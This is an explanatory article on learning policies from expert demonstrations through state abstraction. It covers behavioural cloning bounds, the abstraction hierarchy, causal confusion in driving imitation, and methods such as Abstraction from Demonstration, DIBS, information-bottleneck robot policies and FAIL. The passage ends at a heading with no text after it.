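# Learning policies from expert demonstrations through state abstraction

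## Imitation learning and state abstraction: the ideas needed

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy an expert. The learner gets a record of the situations the expert met and what the expert did in each, but no score for its own attempts, and it has to turn that record into a rule for acting. State abstraction means sorting situations into a smaller number of groups and treating every situation in a group alike. A learner that combines the two first discards most of the information about each situation and then copies the expert using what remains, which leaves it less to learn if it has discarded the right information.

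Imitation learning has used state abstraction almost from the start. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) count ALVINN, a neural network from 1988 that drove a vehicle by imitation, among the earliest successes. Its input was an image of 30 by 32 values and its single hidden layer had five units, so its output could depend on the image only through five numbers. Osa and colleagues also list "What should we imitate?" among the questions a designer has to answer, because recordings of an expert often contain redundant information.

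### Copying an expert

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a horizon H, the number of steps in a run. "Markov" means the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, and J(π) is the average total reward it earns per run.

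The expert is also a policy, written π_E here. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, let it be any policy and do not assume that it is optimal. A demonstration is a list of the states and actions from one run of the expert, without rewards. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, stress that this record shows which actions the expert took but not how likely the expert was to take them. For example, the learner sees that a driver turned right, but not that the driver had an 80% chance of turning right and a 20% chance of turning left.

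In a simple driving example, the state consists of ten yes/no features, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. The driver has two actions, brake and go, and brakes if the light is red or a pedestrian is in the road, and otherwise goes. The other eight features don't affect the choice. They include whether the road is wet, whether the radio is on, and whether a dashboard lamp is lit. The lamp is lit if the driver braked one step earlier. Since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking for a while, the lamp matches the current action on 95% of the steps in the demonstrations.

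Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from such a record. It treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: choose the policy that best predicts the expert's action from the state. With N recorded steps (sᵢ, aᵢ), the most basic loss is the share of steps the policy gets wrong,

L(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[π(sᵢ) ≠ aᵢ],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Practitioners more often minimise the logarithmic loss, −Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), which also works for policies that give probabilities.

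Both losses measure error on states the expert visited. When the learner acts on its own, its actions determine which states it reaches. A small mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. This difference between the states in the demonstrations and those the learner meets in use is a form of distribution shift. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case: a learner that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as H²ε mistakes in a run of H steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the square to the learner's inability to recover after its first mistake, which means it loses every later step as well. With an error rate of 1% and a run of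 100 steps, the learner would lose about 37 steps, compared with one if each mistake affected only a single step.

The worst case is less general than people long took it to be. Foster and colleagues showed that if the expert is deterministic and the learner minimises the logarithmic loss over a set Π of policies that includes the expert's, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

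where π̂ is the learned policy, R the largest total reward a run can bring, |Π| the number of policies in the set, and n the number of demonstrations. The horizon does not appear, although it can come back in through R (if every step earns a reward) or through |Π| (if the learner fits a separate rule for each step). They also lengthened the task for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the learner's shortfall did not grow.

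Any saving in demonstrations from abstraction comes from making the set Π smaller, which lowers the bound. But Π must still contain the expert's policy, which a careless abstraction removes.

### The map φ and the abstract policy

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines a state abstraction as a function φ from the set of states S to a set of abstract states S_φ, which is normally smaller. An abstract policy π_φ assigns actions to abstract states. To act in a real state s, the learner computes φ(s) and takes the action π_φ(φ(s)), so it has to act the same way in all states that φ maps to the same abstract state. Behavioral cloning with an abstraction replaces sᵢ with φ(sᵢ) in the loss.

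In the driver example, an abstraction φ that keeps only the light and the pedestrian groups the 1,024 states into four abstract states of 256 each. The full states allow 2¹⁰²⁴ deterministic policies. The abstract states allow 16, one of which is the driver's own rule.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the criteria that earlier researchers had proposed for which states φ may merge into five levels of strictness. These levels are defined using action values. Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on, and Q* is the same quantity when the policy followed is optimal. The table lists the levels from strictest to loosest.

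| Rung | φ may merge two states only if | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ_model (dynamics-preserving, or bisimulation) | each action brings the same reward in both and leads to each abstract state with the same probability | a one-step model of the task | details that never affect reward or the next abstract state |
| φ_Qπ (value-preserving) | each action has the same value in both, under every policy | the value of any behaviour, good or bad | what happens next |
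| φ_Q* (value-preserving) | each action has the same optimal value in both | how good every action is, given optimal play afterwards | the values of worse policies |
| φ_a* (value-preserving) | the best action is the same and has the same value | the best action and what it is worth | how bad the other actions are |
| φ_π* (action-preserving) | the best action is the same | the best action | all values |

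Any abstraction that meets one of these conditions also meets the weaker ones, so weaker conditions allow more states to be merged. Walsh, Li and Littman illustrate the differences with a small grid world in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The state consists of a horizontal position X, a vertical position Y, a colour and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can raise the colour, for a penalty that grows with the current colour, or raise the counter, for a fixed penalty, but neither action helps it. The φ_Q* abstraction has to keep X, Y and the colour, because the colour determines the penalty for raising it further. The φ_a* abstraction keeps only X and Y, and φ_π* keeps only X.

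Walsh and colleagues report that planning in the abstract problem yields an optimal policy for the real one with every abstraction in the hierarchy except the action-preserving one, φ_π*. Planning with φ_π* can fail, and it does in their grid world, where the abstraction keeps only X. φ_π* may merge a state close to the goal with one far away because the same action is optimal in both. The planner then works with a blend of the two states' rewards and transitions, so it misestimates the value of actions.

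Abel nevertheless lists the value lost on the action-preserving rung as zero. Both statements are right, because a good abstract policy exists on that rung but a planner may miss it. An imitator takes its actions from the demonstrations instead of planning, so the weakness of the bottom rung need not hurt it, and it can use the coarsest abstractions on the ladder. This seems to be the most useful point about the ladder for imitation learning.

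The two ends of the ladder differ greatly in the driver example. A dynamics-preserving abstraction has to keep whether the road is wet, because a car takes longer to stop on a wet road. It can drop the lamp, assuming no reward depends on it, because the lamp's next value depends only on the current action and its current value affects nothing else. An abstraction that preserves this driver's actions can also drop whether the road is wet. The coarsest such abstraction has two abstract states, one for the 768 states in which the driver brakes and one for the 256 in which the driver goes.

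All five conditions require exact equality, which is rare in real environments. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) study conditions that relax this requirement. One merges states whose optimal action values differ by at most some tolerance. But state A may be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart, so someone has to decide how to divide the states into groups.

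### How an abstraction goes wrong

An abstraction is **too fine** when it keeps features the driver's rule doesn't use. Suppose φ keeps the light, the pedestrian and the radio. The learner can still represent the driver's rule, and will find it with enough demonstrations. But each needless yes/no feature doubles the number of abstract states, and the learner has to learn each one separately. An example of the driver braking at a red light with the radio on gives it no information about red lights with the radio off. Keeping all ten features is the extreme case, and it also lets the learner see the lamp.

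An abstraction φ that keeps only the light is too coarse. The abstract state "not red" contains 512 states, half of them with a pedestrian in the road. The driver brakes in that half and goes in the other, but an abstract policy has to pick one action for all 512. Cloning picks the action that is more common in the demonstrations. If pedestrians appear on 2% of the steps without a red light, the learner goes whenever the light is not red. It is wrong on only 2% of those steps, but on each of them it drives at a pedestrian. More demonstrations will not help, because no policy that depends only on the light can match the driver's rule.

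**The lamp in place of the light.** Let φ keep the pedestrian and the lamp. As long as red lights last several steps, cloning learns the rule "brake if there is a pedestrian or the lamp is lit". This rule is wrong on at most 5% of the demonstration steps, but its errors all occur when the driver switches between going and braking, because the lamp records the previous action and differs from the current one exactly then. These switches are the only steps on which the driver makes a decision, and they occur about once in 20 steps.

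When the learner drives, the result is much worse than 5%, because the lamp now records the learner's own last action. If the car is moving when the traffic light turns red, the lamp is off, so the car doesn't brake. It runs every red light until a pedestrian steps out and it brakes. Braking turns the lamp on, which makes the car brake again, so it never starts moving again.

The lamp example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), which uses a dashboard light in the same way. The paper uses the term causal misidentification for cloned policies that fail because they mistake what caused the expert's actions, and warns that such a policy can predict well even on held-out demonstrations. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells the story with two models, one that sees the dashboard and one with the dashboard masked out. The model that sees the dashboard has more information,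 but it learns to brake only when the light is on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes the correlation between the light and braking to a common cause, a hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake and, through the braking, turns on the light.

A learner would pass a test that used only more recordings of the same driver. Lyle (2022) argues more generally in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that cross-validation, the standard check on held-back data, cannot show how a model handles shifts that its developer did not foresee and build into the test.

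### The expert, the task and the learner

Talk of "relevant features" tends to run together what the expert attends to, what the task requires, and what the learner's abstraction keeps.

Here, the features an expert attends to are those whose change would change the expert's action. For the driver, these are the light and the pedestrian. The driver's gaze is only evidence of which features these are, since people look at many things without acting on them. The learner's sensors may not detect all of these features. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports earlier work which found that when the expert and learner have different sensory inputs, copying the expert may not earn a high reward.

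What the task requires depends on how it is scored. If the score counts collisions, a wet road matters, and a driver who ignores it is not the best driver possible. A perfect copy of this driver would have perfect fidelity, meaning that it reproduces the expert's choices on the states the expert visits, but it would still skid. An expert can also respond to something irrelevant to the task, such as a driver who brakes whenever a certain song comes on the radio. The song doesn't affect the road, so a dynamics-preserving abstraction may merge "song" with "no song", and the learner then cannot copy the habit. Whether that is a loss depends on the application, since Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that some applications call for exact imitation while others need only a similar result, however it is achieved. The ladder's guarantees concern optimal behaviour, so they apply to the expert's behaviour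 only to the extent that the expert is optimal.

The designer or a training procedure determines what the abstraction φ keeps, which need not match what the expert attended to or what the task requires. In the lamp example, the expert attended to the light and the task required it, but φ kept something else that happened to fit the recorded demonstrations.

Researchers hold four views on where a good φ should come from. The first is that the learner should keep only what predicts the expert's action. For the driver, that means the light and the pedestrian if learning succeeds, and the lamp if it fails. The second is that the learner should keep whatever determines the consequences of actions, including the wet road, whether or not the expert noticed it. Supporters of the third doubt that states and actions alone can identify the relevant features, so they use another source, such as a description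 in words, a record of the expert's gaze, or a list of known objects. Supporters of the fourth keep the learner's full input and change the demonstrations so that a stand-in like the lamp no longer predicts the expert's action.

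## First view: keep only what predicts the expert's action

When an expert reacts to something, the expert's actions change as it changes. A learner can therefore test each recorded feature by leaving it out and checking whether the actions become harder to predict. If they don't, a learner that only has to reproduce those actions doesn't need the feature. In the driver's record, for example, braking is just as predictable without the radio but much less predictable without the traffic light.

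The test needs only the demonstrations. *Automatic State Abstraction from Demonstration* (Cobo, Zang and colleagues, 2011) compares it with asking people which features matter, which would require an interface for presenting the features and people who understand what each one means for the task. Someone who plays a video game well can demonstrate it without having thought about which parts of the screen they use.

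They also expect the set of useful features to be small, because people tend to follow simple rules that work well enough, and a rule for acting usually depends on fewer features than an estimate of future reward does. A household robot has many sensors, but any one task needs only a few of them. In their example, a robot learning a piano piece needs only the position of its fingers relative to the keys to play a chord, and only the number of notes it has already played to choose the next one.

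Their most interesting argument is that demonstrations can reveal the relevant features even when they aren't good enough to copy. Several actions may be equally good in the same state, as when a player can dodge a car by going left or right. An ordinary classifier treats a recorded "left" as evidence that "right" was wrong. This mistake does much less harm when the learner is only selecting features, because the car's position only has to help predict the action.

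### Abstraction from Demonstration

Cobo and colleagues built a method on this argument called Abstraction from Demonstration (AfD). AfD uses the demonstrations only to choose φ, then learns a policy on the abstract states by trial and error, using a reward.

The main way of choosing φ is backward removal. A decision-tree learner called C4.5 predicts the demonstrator's action from all the features. The procedure then leaves out each feature in turn and removes the one whose absence lowers accuracy the least. It repeats this on the remaining features until the next removal would reduce the current accuracy by more than 2%, or bring it more than 10% below the full set's accuracy. The 10% limit stops many small losses from adding up. "Accuracy" here means the improvement over always guessing the most common action. Cobo and colleagues also tried limits of 1% and 5% and selected much the same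 features.

Suppose the light is red on 30% of the driver's steps and a pedestrian is in the road on 2% of the others. The driver then brakes on 31.4% of the steps, so always guessing "go" is right 68.6% of the time, and perfect prediction improves on this by 31.4 percentage points. Given enough data, the procedure first removes the radio, the wet road and the lamp, because none of them improves the prediction when the light and the pedestrian are known. Removing the pedestrian would lower accuracy by 1.4 points, or 4.5% of the improvement, so the procedure stops with the two features the driver uses. It keeps the lamp only if the record doesn't include the light, since the lamp is then the best remaining predictor of most braking.

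Cobo and colleagues argue that, with unlimited data, removal never makes the predictions worse. This is true only if the limits are zero, because the 2% rule accepts small losses. If pedestrians appeared on 0.5% of the steps without a red light, leaving them out would reduce the improvement by about 1.2%, so the procedure would drop them.

They tried a second selector, which looks for features that each predict the action well but overlap little with one another. It runs separately on each person's demonstrations and keeps the features that were useful for at least half of the people.

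The second stage is Monte Carlo reinforcement learning, which works as follows:

1. Start an episode from a random state and action, then follow the current policy to the end.
2. For each pair of abstract state and action that occurred, add up the rewards from its first occurrence to the end of the episode.
3. Set Q(φ(s), a), the estimated value of action a in abstract state φ(s), to the average of these totals over all episodes so far.
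4. Change the policy to choose the action with the highest estimate in each abstract state, and repeat until performance stops improving.

Cobo and colleagues chose this method because more common ones, such as Q-learning, estimate an action's value from the value of the next abstract state, which can be misleading when φ preserves only the best action.

Cobo and colleagues tested AfD on two games. In Pong, the agent moves a paddle to return a ball and earns 10 points per return, up to 60 in an episode. The state has five features: the heights of the two paddles, the two coordinates of the ball and its angle. In Frogger, the player leads a frog across a road and a river. The state has 306 features, each recording what is in one grid cell relative to the frog. Fourteen non-experts practised Frogger for three minutes, then played for ten. The researchers kept only the 464 games these people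 won and removed repeated records of the player pausing.

| | Pong: average return | Frogger: success with all 464 demonstrations | Frogger: success with the best player's 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 56.5 | 31–55% | 55% |
| Direct cloning on all features | 15.7 | 43.9% | 17.1% |
| AfD with backward removal | 60.0 | 97.4% | 88.3% |
| AfD with the second selector | – | 97.0% | – |

AfD used a reward and direct cloning did not, so abstraction alone does not explain the gap between them. The Frogger agent received 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for dying and lost one for every other step. It won 97% of its games after learning from people who won at most 55% of theirs. Practice with a reward can explain such a large improvement over the teachers much better than dropping features can.

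Reinforcement learning on the full state is a fairer comparison for judging what the abstraction contributed, because it uses the reward but no abstraction. On Pong, the standard method Sarsa also reached 60.0, but it needed 2,554 episodes of practice, while AfD needed 59 plus the 23 demonstration episodes. AfD dropped only the opponent's position, which has 24 possible values, and this cut the number of states from about six million to about 250,000. Some of the difference in episodes may come from the two methods' different learning algorithms.

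On Frogger, reinforcement learning made little progress without the abstraction. The researchers stopped the run that used all 306 features after almost 1.7 million steps, when it had filled 19 gigabytes of memory and was still winning fewer than 0.2% of its games. It almost never reached the same state twice, so it could not reuse what it had learned. AfD kept 9 to 12 of the features and did better within 1,000 steps. With all the demonstrations, the features it kept always included the cells on either side of the frog and the three nearest cells in the row ahead.

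With only the best player's demonstrations, AfD missed one of the five key cells, and Cobo and colleagues blame this for the fall to 88.3%. The result still supports their claim that relevance is easier to learn than the rule itself, since 24 games were enough to find nearly all the important features but produced a clone that won only 17.1% of the time. They do not report results for a clone trained on the selected features without any reward, which would have measured how much abstraction helps imitation itself.

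### Abstraction as compression

Backward removal can only keep or drop whole features, and its stopping limits are rules of thumb. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, allow φ to group states in any way at all and put an explicit price on each group. They ask for the φ that minimises

J[φ] = |S_φ| + β · E_{s∼ρ_E}[ V^{π_E}(s) − V^{π_φ}(φ(s)) ].

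Here |S_φ| is the number of abstract states. V^π(s) is the expected total reward from state s under policy π, with later rewards counting for less. The distribution ρ_E gives the share of time the expert spends in each state, so the second term is the value lost by following the abstract policy π_φ instead of the expert, averaged over the expert's states. The number β sets how heavily this loss counts relative to the number of abstract states. With β = 10, an extra abstract state is worth adding only if it reduces the average loss by at least 0.1.

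Abel and colleagues know of no efficient way to minimise J, so they replace both terms with quantities that are easier to handle:

Ĵ[φ] = H(S_φ) + β · E_{s∼ρ_E}[ D_KL( π_E(·|s) ‖ π_φ(·|φ(s)) ) ].

The entropy H(S_φ) = −Σ ρ_φ(s_φ) log₂ ρ_φ(s_φ), where ρ_φ(s_φ) is the share of time the expert spends in abstract state s_φ, is roughly the average number of bits it takes to say which abstract state the expert is in. It is zero for a single abstract state and two bits for four equally common ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of action probabilities, q, is from another, p:

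D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log₂( p(a) / q(a) ).

The KL divergence D(p‖q) between the expert's action distribution p and the abstract policy's distribution q is zero if the two are the same. If the expert turns right with probability 80% and left with probability 20%, and the abstract policy gives each action 50%, the divergence is 0.28 bits. It is infinite if q rules out an action that p allows.

The new objective is a form of the information bottleneck, which penalises the information a representation keeps about its input and favours information that predicts a target. Here the input is the state and the target is the expert's action. The formula no longer includes rewards, though Abel and colleagues prove a loose bound that relates the objective to J.

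Their algorithm, DIBS (Deterministic Information Bottleneck for State abstraction), takes the expert's action probabilities π_E and state frequencies ρ_E as given. It starts from a random grouping, with as many abstract states available as real ones, then repeats four updates.

1. **Score every possible placement.** For each real state s and abstract state s_φ, compute j(s, s_φ) = log ρ_φ(s_φ) − β · D_KL( π_E(·|s) ‖ π_φ(·|s_φ) ).
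2. **Move each state** to the abstract state where it scores highest: φ(s) = argmax j(s, s_φ).
3. **Recompute how common each abstract state is**, by adding up the frequencies of its members: ρ_φ(s_φ) = Σ ρ_E(s), over all s with φ(s) = s_φ.
4. **Recompute the abstract policy** as the average of what the expert does in the member states, weighted by how often the expert visits them: π_φ(a|s_φ) = Σ π_E(a|s) ρ_E(s) / Σ ρ_E(s), over the same states.

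The first part of the DIBS score favours groups that are already common, and the second penalises groups in which the expert acts differently than in the state being assigned. A group that loses all its members has frequency zero and a score of minus infinity, so no state is assigned to it again. DIBS stops when an update changes φ, ρ_φ and π_φ by less than a small tolerance. It finds only a local minimum, so a different random start can give a different abstraction.

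In the driver example, putting every state in one group gives zero entropy and an average divergence of 0.90 bits, so the objective is 0.90β. Using one group for braking and one for going gives an entropy of 0.90 bits and zero divergence, so the objective is 0.90. A single group therefore has the lower objective whenever β is below 1. The same holds for any task, because an abstract state cannot give more information about the action than it takes to identify that state, so β must be at least 1 for any useful abstraction.

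Abel and colleagues tested DIBS on Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid divided by walls into four connected rooms. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. Each move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time. The expert follows the optimal policy but acts at random 5% of the time, which keeps the divergence finite.

At β = 1, DIBS found an abstraction with four abstract states, roughly one per direction of movement, and its policy was worth nearly as much as the expert's. Two abstract states were almost enough to reach that value, but with only one, the best policies lost about 0.45 in value. Raising β to 2 and then to 20 produced five and nine abstract states, but the policies gained no more value. Some abstract policies did slightly better than the expert because the expert's random moves lowered its value a little.

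Abel and colleagues also ran SIBS, a version that assigns states to groups with probabilities. SIBS didn't improve until β reached 1, whereas DIBS improved quickly between 0 and 1. They suspect that SIBS has a harder search problem. But below β = 1 the objective favours a single group, so SIBS may have correctly optimised a poor objective, while DIBS did better because it got stuck before merging all the states.

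A video game has too many possible screens to list in this way, so the Breakout experiment used a neural network with two parts. The first part turns four consecutive screens into a code of 25 numbers, and the second turns the code into action probabilities. To produce the code, the first part outputs a mean and a spread, and the code is drawn at random from the resulting bell curve. The training loss includes a penalty that grows as this curve diverges from a fixed standard one. On average, the penalty is at least as large as the information the code carries about the screens, so reducing the penalty limits that information. Researchers call this a variational bottleneck, and much of the later work on robots uses it.

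As β rose, the Breakout agent copied its expert better, though its score levelled off below the expert's. Abel and colleagues suspect that the code's 25 numbers were too few. When they tried to reconstruct the screens from the code, the results were poor at β = 2 but showed the position of the paddle and the shape of the remaining bricks at β = 2,048.

These experiments test how small an abstraction can be, but they provide little evidence about how many demonstrations it takes to find one. In Four Rooms, DIBS was given the expert's exact action probabilities in every state, which a finite set of demonstrations does not provide. In Breakout, the expert was available for 2,000 training episodes. Abel and colleagues leave for future work the question of how abstraction affects the amount of data needed.

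### Bottlenecks in robot cloning

Cobo's agent got its reward from the game. Robots in homes and factories usually have no such score, so a robot learner that takes the first view often has to find the abstraction and the policy together, from demonstrations alone. Its input also includes camera images, in which no single pixel is a feature that one could sensibly keep or drop. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning*, deal with both problems by adding one term to the ordinary cloning loss:

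L = E[ ‖π(x) − a‖² + β · I(x; z) ].

The vector x combines image features, the robot's joint and gripper readings and, in some tasks, a written instruction. The network compresses x into a code z and computes the action from z. The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much one can learn about x from z. In this formula β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β means a coarser code, the opposite of its effect in DIBS. Most of the β values used lie between 0.0001 and 0.005.

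Computing I(x; z) directly is infeasible for a large network, so Bai and colleagues estimate it with a second network that learns to distinguish real pairs (x, z) from pairs with shuffled codes. The easier the two kinds of pairs are to tell apart, the more information z carries about x.

On 14 simulated tasks from the CortexBench benchmark, the extra term raised the average success rate of each of the six models tested by 1.3 to 4.7 percentage points. The best model went from 73.4% to 78.1%. The gains were larger on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which one robot arm follows written instructions. Four models gained 4.2 to 8.9 points there, and the strongest went from 48.2% to 53.8%. A larger policy that generates actions by diffusion went from 78% to 84% on LIBERO's longest tasks. The term also helped when the learner had only 10 demonstrations per task, and in most tests on a real robot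 arm.

Success rates rose on average, but the gains were uneven. One model fell from 68.0% to 54.7% at pressing a button while rising from 58.7% to 74.7% at picking objects from a bin. Results also varied a lot between the three training runs. One of the weaker LIBERO models rose from 16.5% to 27.7% on one set of tasks, but the higher figure had a standard deviation of 12 points. Bai and colleagues used different values of β for different models and tasks, and on CortexBench they reported each run's best checkpoint. If they chose β using the same success rates they reported, the bottleneck had more chances to score well than the plain clone did.

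They support the method with a theorem that the gap between a policy's error on the demonstrations and its error on new data shrinks as I(x; z) falls. The theorem assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the demonstrations, so it does not cover distribution shift. They acknowledge that they have hardly tested changes in environment or task. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) similarly criticises earlier bottleneck analysis of cloning for considering only generalisation on the training task.

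Several groups have continued this line of work. *IronMan* (2026) applies a bottleneck to video features, which mix visual detail with motion and are hard to separate into useful and useless parts. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) divides the learning between demonstrations and reinforcement learning much as AfD does. It learns a small bottleneck code from demonstrations, freezes the cloned policy, and then uses reinforcement learning to adjust only the code. Reinforcement learning can thus improve the robot's behaviour without searching through every possible action.

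Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation*, moved the bottleneck to a different part of the network. The policy they used starts from random noise and repeatedly removes some of it until a sequence of actions remains. It already compresses a 3D scan of the scene into 64 or 128 numbers, but then passes them to a network with about 250 million parameters. Despite the compressed input, this network still produced useless features, and switching some of them off after training could improve results. Switching off a whole block raised success on three of four tasks and lowered it on the fourth.

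They therefore put a variational bottleneck on those internal features and let it depend on the current scene. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, average success rose from 56.6% to 63.8% with one network design and from 62.7% to 67.0% with another. With 10 demonstrations per task, the gains on two other benchmarks were 3.1 to 5.1 points. On a real robot stacking cups, success rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two successes in 15 trials. In one of the two designs, some information can bypass the bottleneck through other connections, so the method filters features but doesn't force the whole policy to depend on a compressed state.

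Simpler ways of discarding information did much worse in their tests. Across four tasks, the unmodified policy averaged 63.8% and their method averaged 71.6%. A plain information bottleneck averaged 63.1%, helping on two tasks and hurting on two, and a policy with narrower layers averaged 55.8%. Without access to the scene, their bottleneck averaged 66.4%.

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence against a general-purpose bottleneck. It studies a small policy, with 48.9 million parameters, whose image encoder splits each camera view into 256 patches and represents each patch as a vector, or token. The paper compares two ways of discarding information. The first is a hard limit, where the policy builds 48 new tokens per view from the original 256, and the instruction influences what goes into them. The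 second applies the variational penalty to every token. The table gives success on LIBERO as a whole and on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks that share the same scene, so the robot can tell which task to do only from the instruction.

| | No penalty: all of LIBERO | No penalty: LIBERO-Goal | With penalty: all of LIBERO | With penalty: LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 tokens per view | 83.2% | 55.8% | 77.8% | 33.6% |
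| 48 tokens per view | 97.0% | 95.8% | 75.9% | 33.0% |

The hard limit helped a great deal, while the penalty badly hurt performance. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to what each one discards. When they kept the image fixed and swapped in another task's instruction, the 48 tokens changed by 49.7%, so the policy was selecting different visual details for each task. With the penalty, the change fell to 13.6%. The penalty pushes every token towards the same standard curve, regardless of which details the task needs, and so loses detail the robot needs to carry out the task. With all 256 tokens and the penalty, the visual code still identified the right LIBERO-Goal task 99.9% of the time, but the robot completed it only 33.6% of the time.

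This seems to contradict Bai and colleagues, whose bottleneck raised their strongest model's score on LIBERO-Goal from 76.2% to 83.8%. But they penalised a single code that combined images, readings and instruction, whereas Chen and colleagues penalised each visual token separately. The two papers also estimate information differently and start from policies of very different quality. Chen and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed, which matters little for a drop of 60 points but leaves the smaller differences uncertain. Neither group tested the other's penalty on its own policy, so I would not favour either result.

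In both Zhang's and Chen's results, compression worked best when it depended on the current scene or instruction, because the details that predict the expert's action differ between situations.

Chen and colleagues also tested how well a policy can learn what to look at from demonstrations alone. When the image encoder started from random weights and learned only from the demonstrations, the policy succeeded on 78.1% of LIBERO trials. With an encoder that was pretrained on a large collection of images and then kept fixed, the policy succeeded on 77.2%. Training the pretrained encoder further on the demonstrations raised success to 97.0%. Predicting the expert's actions thus worked much better for refining visual features the encoder already had than for learning them from scratch.

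## Second view: keep what determines the consequences of actions

Supporters of the second view argue that φ should keep whatever determines the results of actions, so that the learner can plan, recover from mistakes and improve on the expert. Keeping only the features that help predict the expert's next action, as in the first view, is enough if the learner just has to repeat that action. But a learner that has slid past a stop line may have no recorded action to repeat, so it has to work out what braking or driving on would do from there. If its abstraction leaves out that the road is wet because the expert ignored it, the learner can't predict how far the car will slide.

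### How merging by action misleads a learner

Cobo and colleagues describe the problem themselves, although their method, Abstraction from Demonstration, belongs to the first view. In their example, two states s₁ and s₂ have the same best action, a₁, but only s₂ pays a reward for it. An abstraction that merges states by action puts both into one abstract state, A. One way to fill in the details is as follows:

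- In the start state, a₁ leads to s₁ and a₂ leads to s₂. Neither action pays anything.
- In s₁, a₁ leads to s₂ and pays nothing.
- In s₂, a₁ pays 1 and ends the run.
- In both s₁ and s₂, a₂ ends the run without a reward.
- Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

The better first action is a₂, which is worth 0.9, while a₁ is worth 0.81.

Q-learning estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the best estimate in the next state. In the abstract problem, both first actions give no reward and lead to A, so they get the same estimate, whatever value Q-learning gives to A and however long it trains. If the learner tries the two first actions equally often and then always takes a₁, its estimate for A settles at about 0.95 and its estimate for each first action at about 0.86.

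The abstraction breaks the Markov property, because the result of taking a₁ in A now depends on how the agent got there. Monte Carlo learning still finds the better action, because it compares the total rewards that follow each first action, which are 0.9 and 0.81.

A planner can't avoid the problem this way, because it works with a blend of the merged states, which Abel defines by giving each real state a weight. In A, the weights on s₁ and s₂ determine whether a₁ appears to give a reward of 0, 1 or something in between, and no choice of weights is right for both routes. In a dynamics-preserving abstraction the weights make no difference, because each action has the same consequences in all the merged states.

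### Bisimulation when the expert's actions are missing

The first view also requires a record of the expert's actions, but a robot that watches someone do a task sees only a sequence of situations. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) studies this case, where the learner can't see the expert's actions and so has to match their consequences.

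The FAIL algorithm learns a separate policy for each time step. At step h, it runs the policies it has already learned, tries random actions and records the observations that follow. It then chooses the policy whose next observations would look most like the expert's at step h + 1. A discriminator searches for a function f whose average differs most between the two sets of observations, and FAIL trains the policy to make that difference small.

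The discriminator can't be free to use any function. Two camera images are almost never identical, so an unrestricted discriminator could separate the expert's images from those of a perfect copy by memorising them. It would then find the same difference for good and bad policies. But a discriminator with too few functions misses differences that matter. A state abstraction gives a sensible limit, which is to allow only functions that have a single value in each abstract state. Sun and colleagues show that this loses nothing if any two observations x and x′ that φ merges meet three conditions:

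1. **Equal cost:** c(x) = c(x′).
2. **Equal expert behaviour:** π_E(a | x) = π_E(a | x′) for every action a.
3. **Equal abstract transitions:** Σ P(x″ | x, a) = Σ P(x″ | x′, a) for every action a and abstract state s, where both sums run over the observations x″ that φ maps to s.

Bisimulation usually requires observations in the same group to have equal costs and equal abstract transitions. Sun and colleagues also require equal expert behaviour, because the discriminator has to represent the expected cost of following the expert from each observation. This expected cost is the same for every observation in a group if the expert acts the same way at each one and each action leads to the same groups.

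The abstraction also limits how many observations the discriminator needs. The usual measure is how well its functions can fit noise. Each of N observations gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and f, with values between −1 and 1, is chosen to agree with the signs as well as possible. Since f has one value per abstract state, the best choice for each state is the sign of the total over its observations. In a state with c observations, most of the signs cancel, so the size of the total is at most √c on average. The sum of these bounds over all abstract states is largest when the observations are spread evenly, where it equals |S_φ| · √(N/|S_φ|) = √(N|S_φ|). Dividing by N gives an average fit of at most √(|S_φ|/N).

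With 400 observations and the driver's four abstract states (light and pedestrian), this term is 0.1. With all 1,024 states it is 1.6, which is too large to guarantee anything, because even a perfect fit would score only 1. Also keeping whether the road is wet doubles the abstract states to eight, so getting back to 0.1 takes 800 observations.

Sun and colleagues assume that φ is given. Their experiments on simulated control tasks used a different kind of discriminator, so they don't show how well the method would work with an abstraction learned from data.

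### Comparing the expert's future actions

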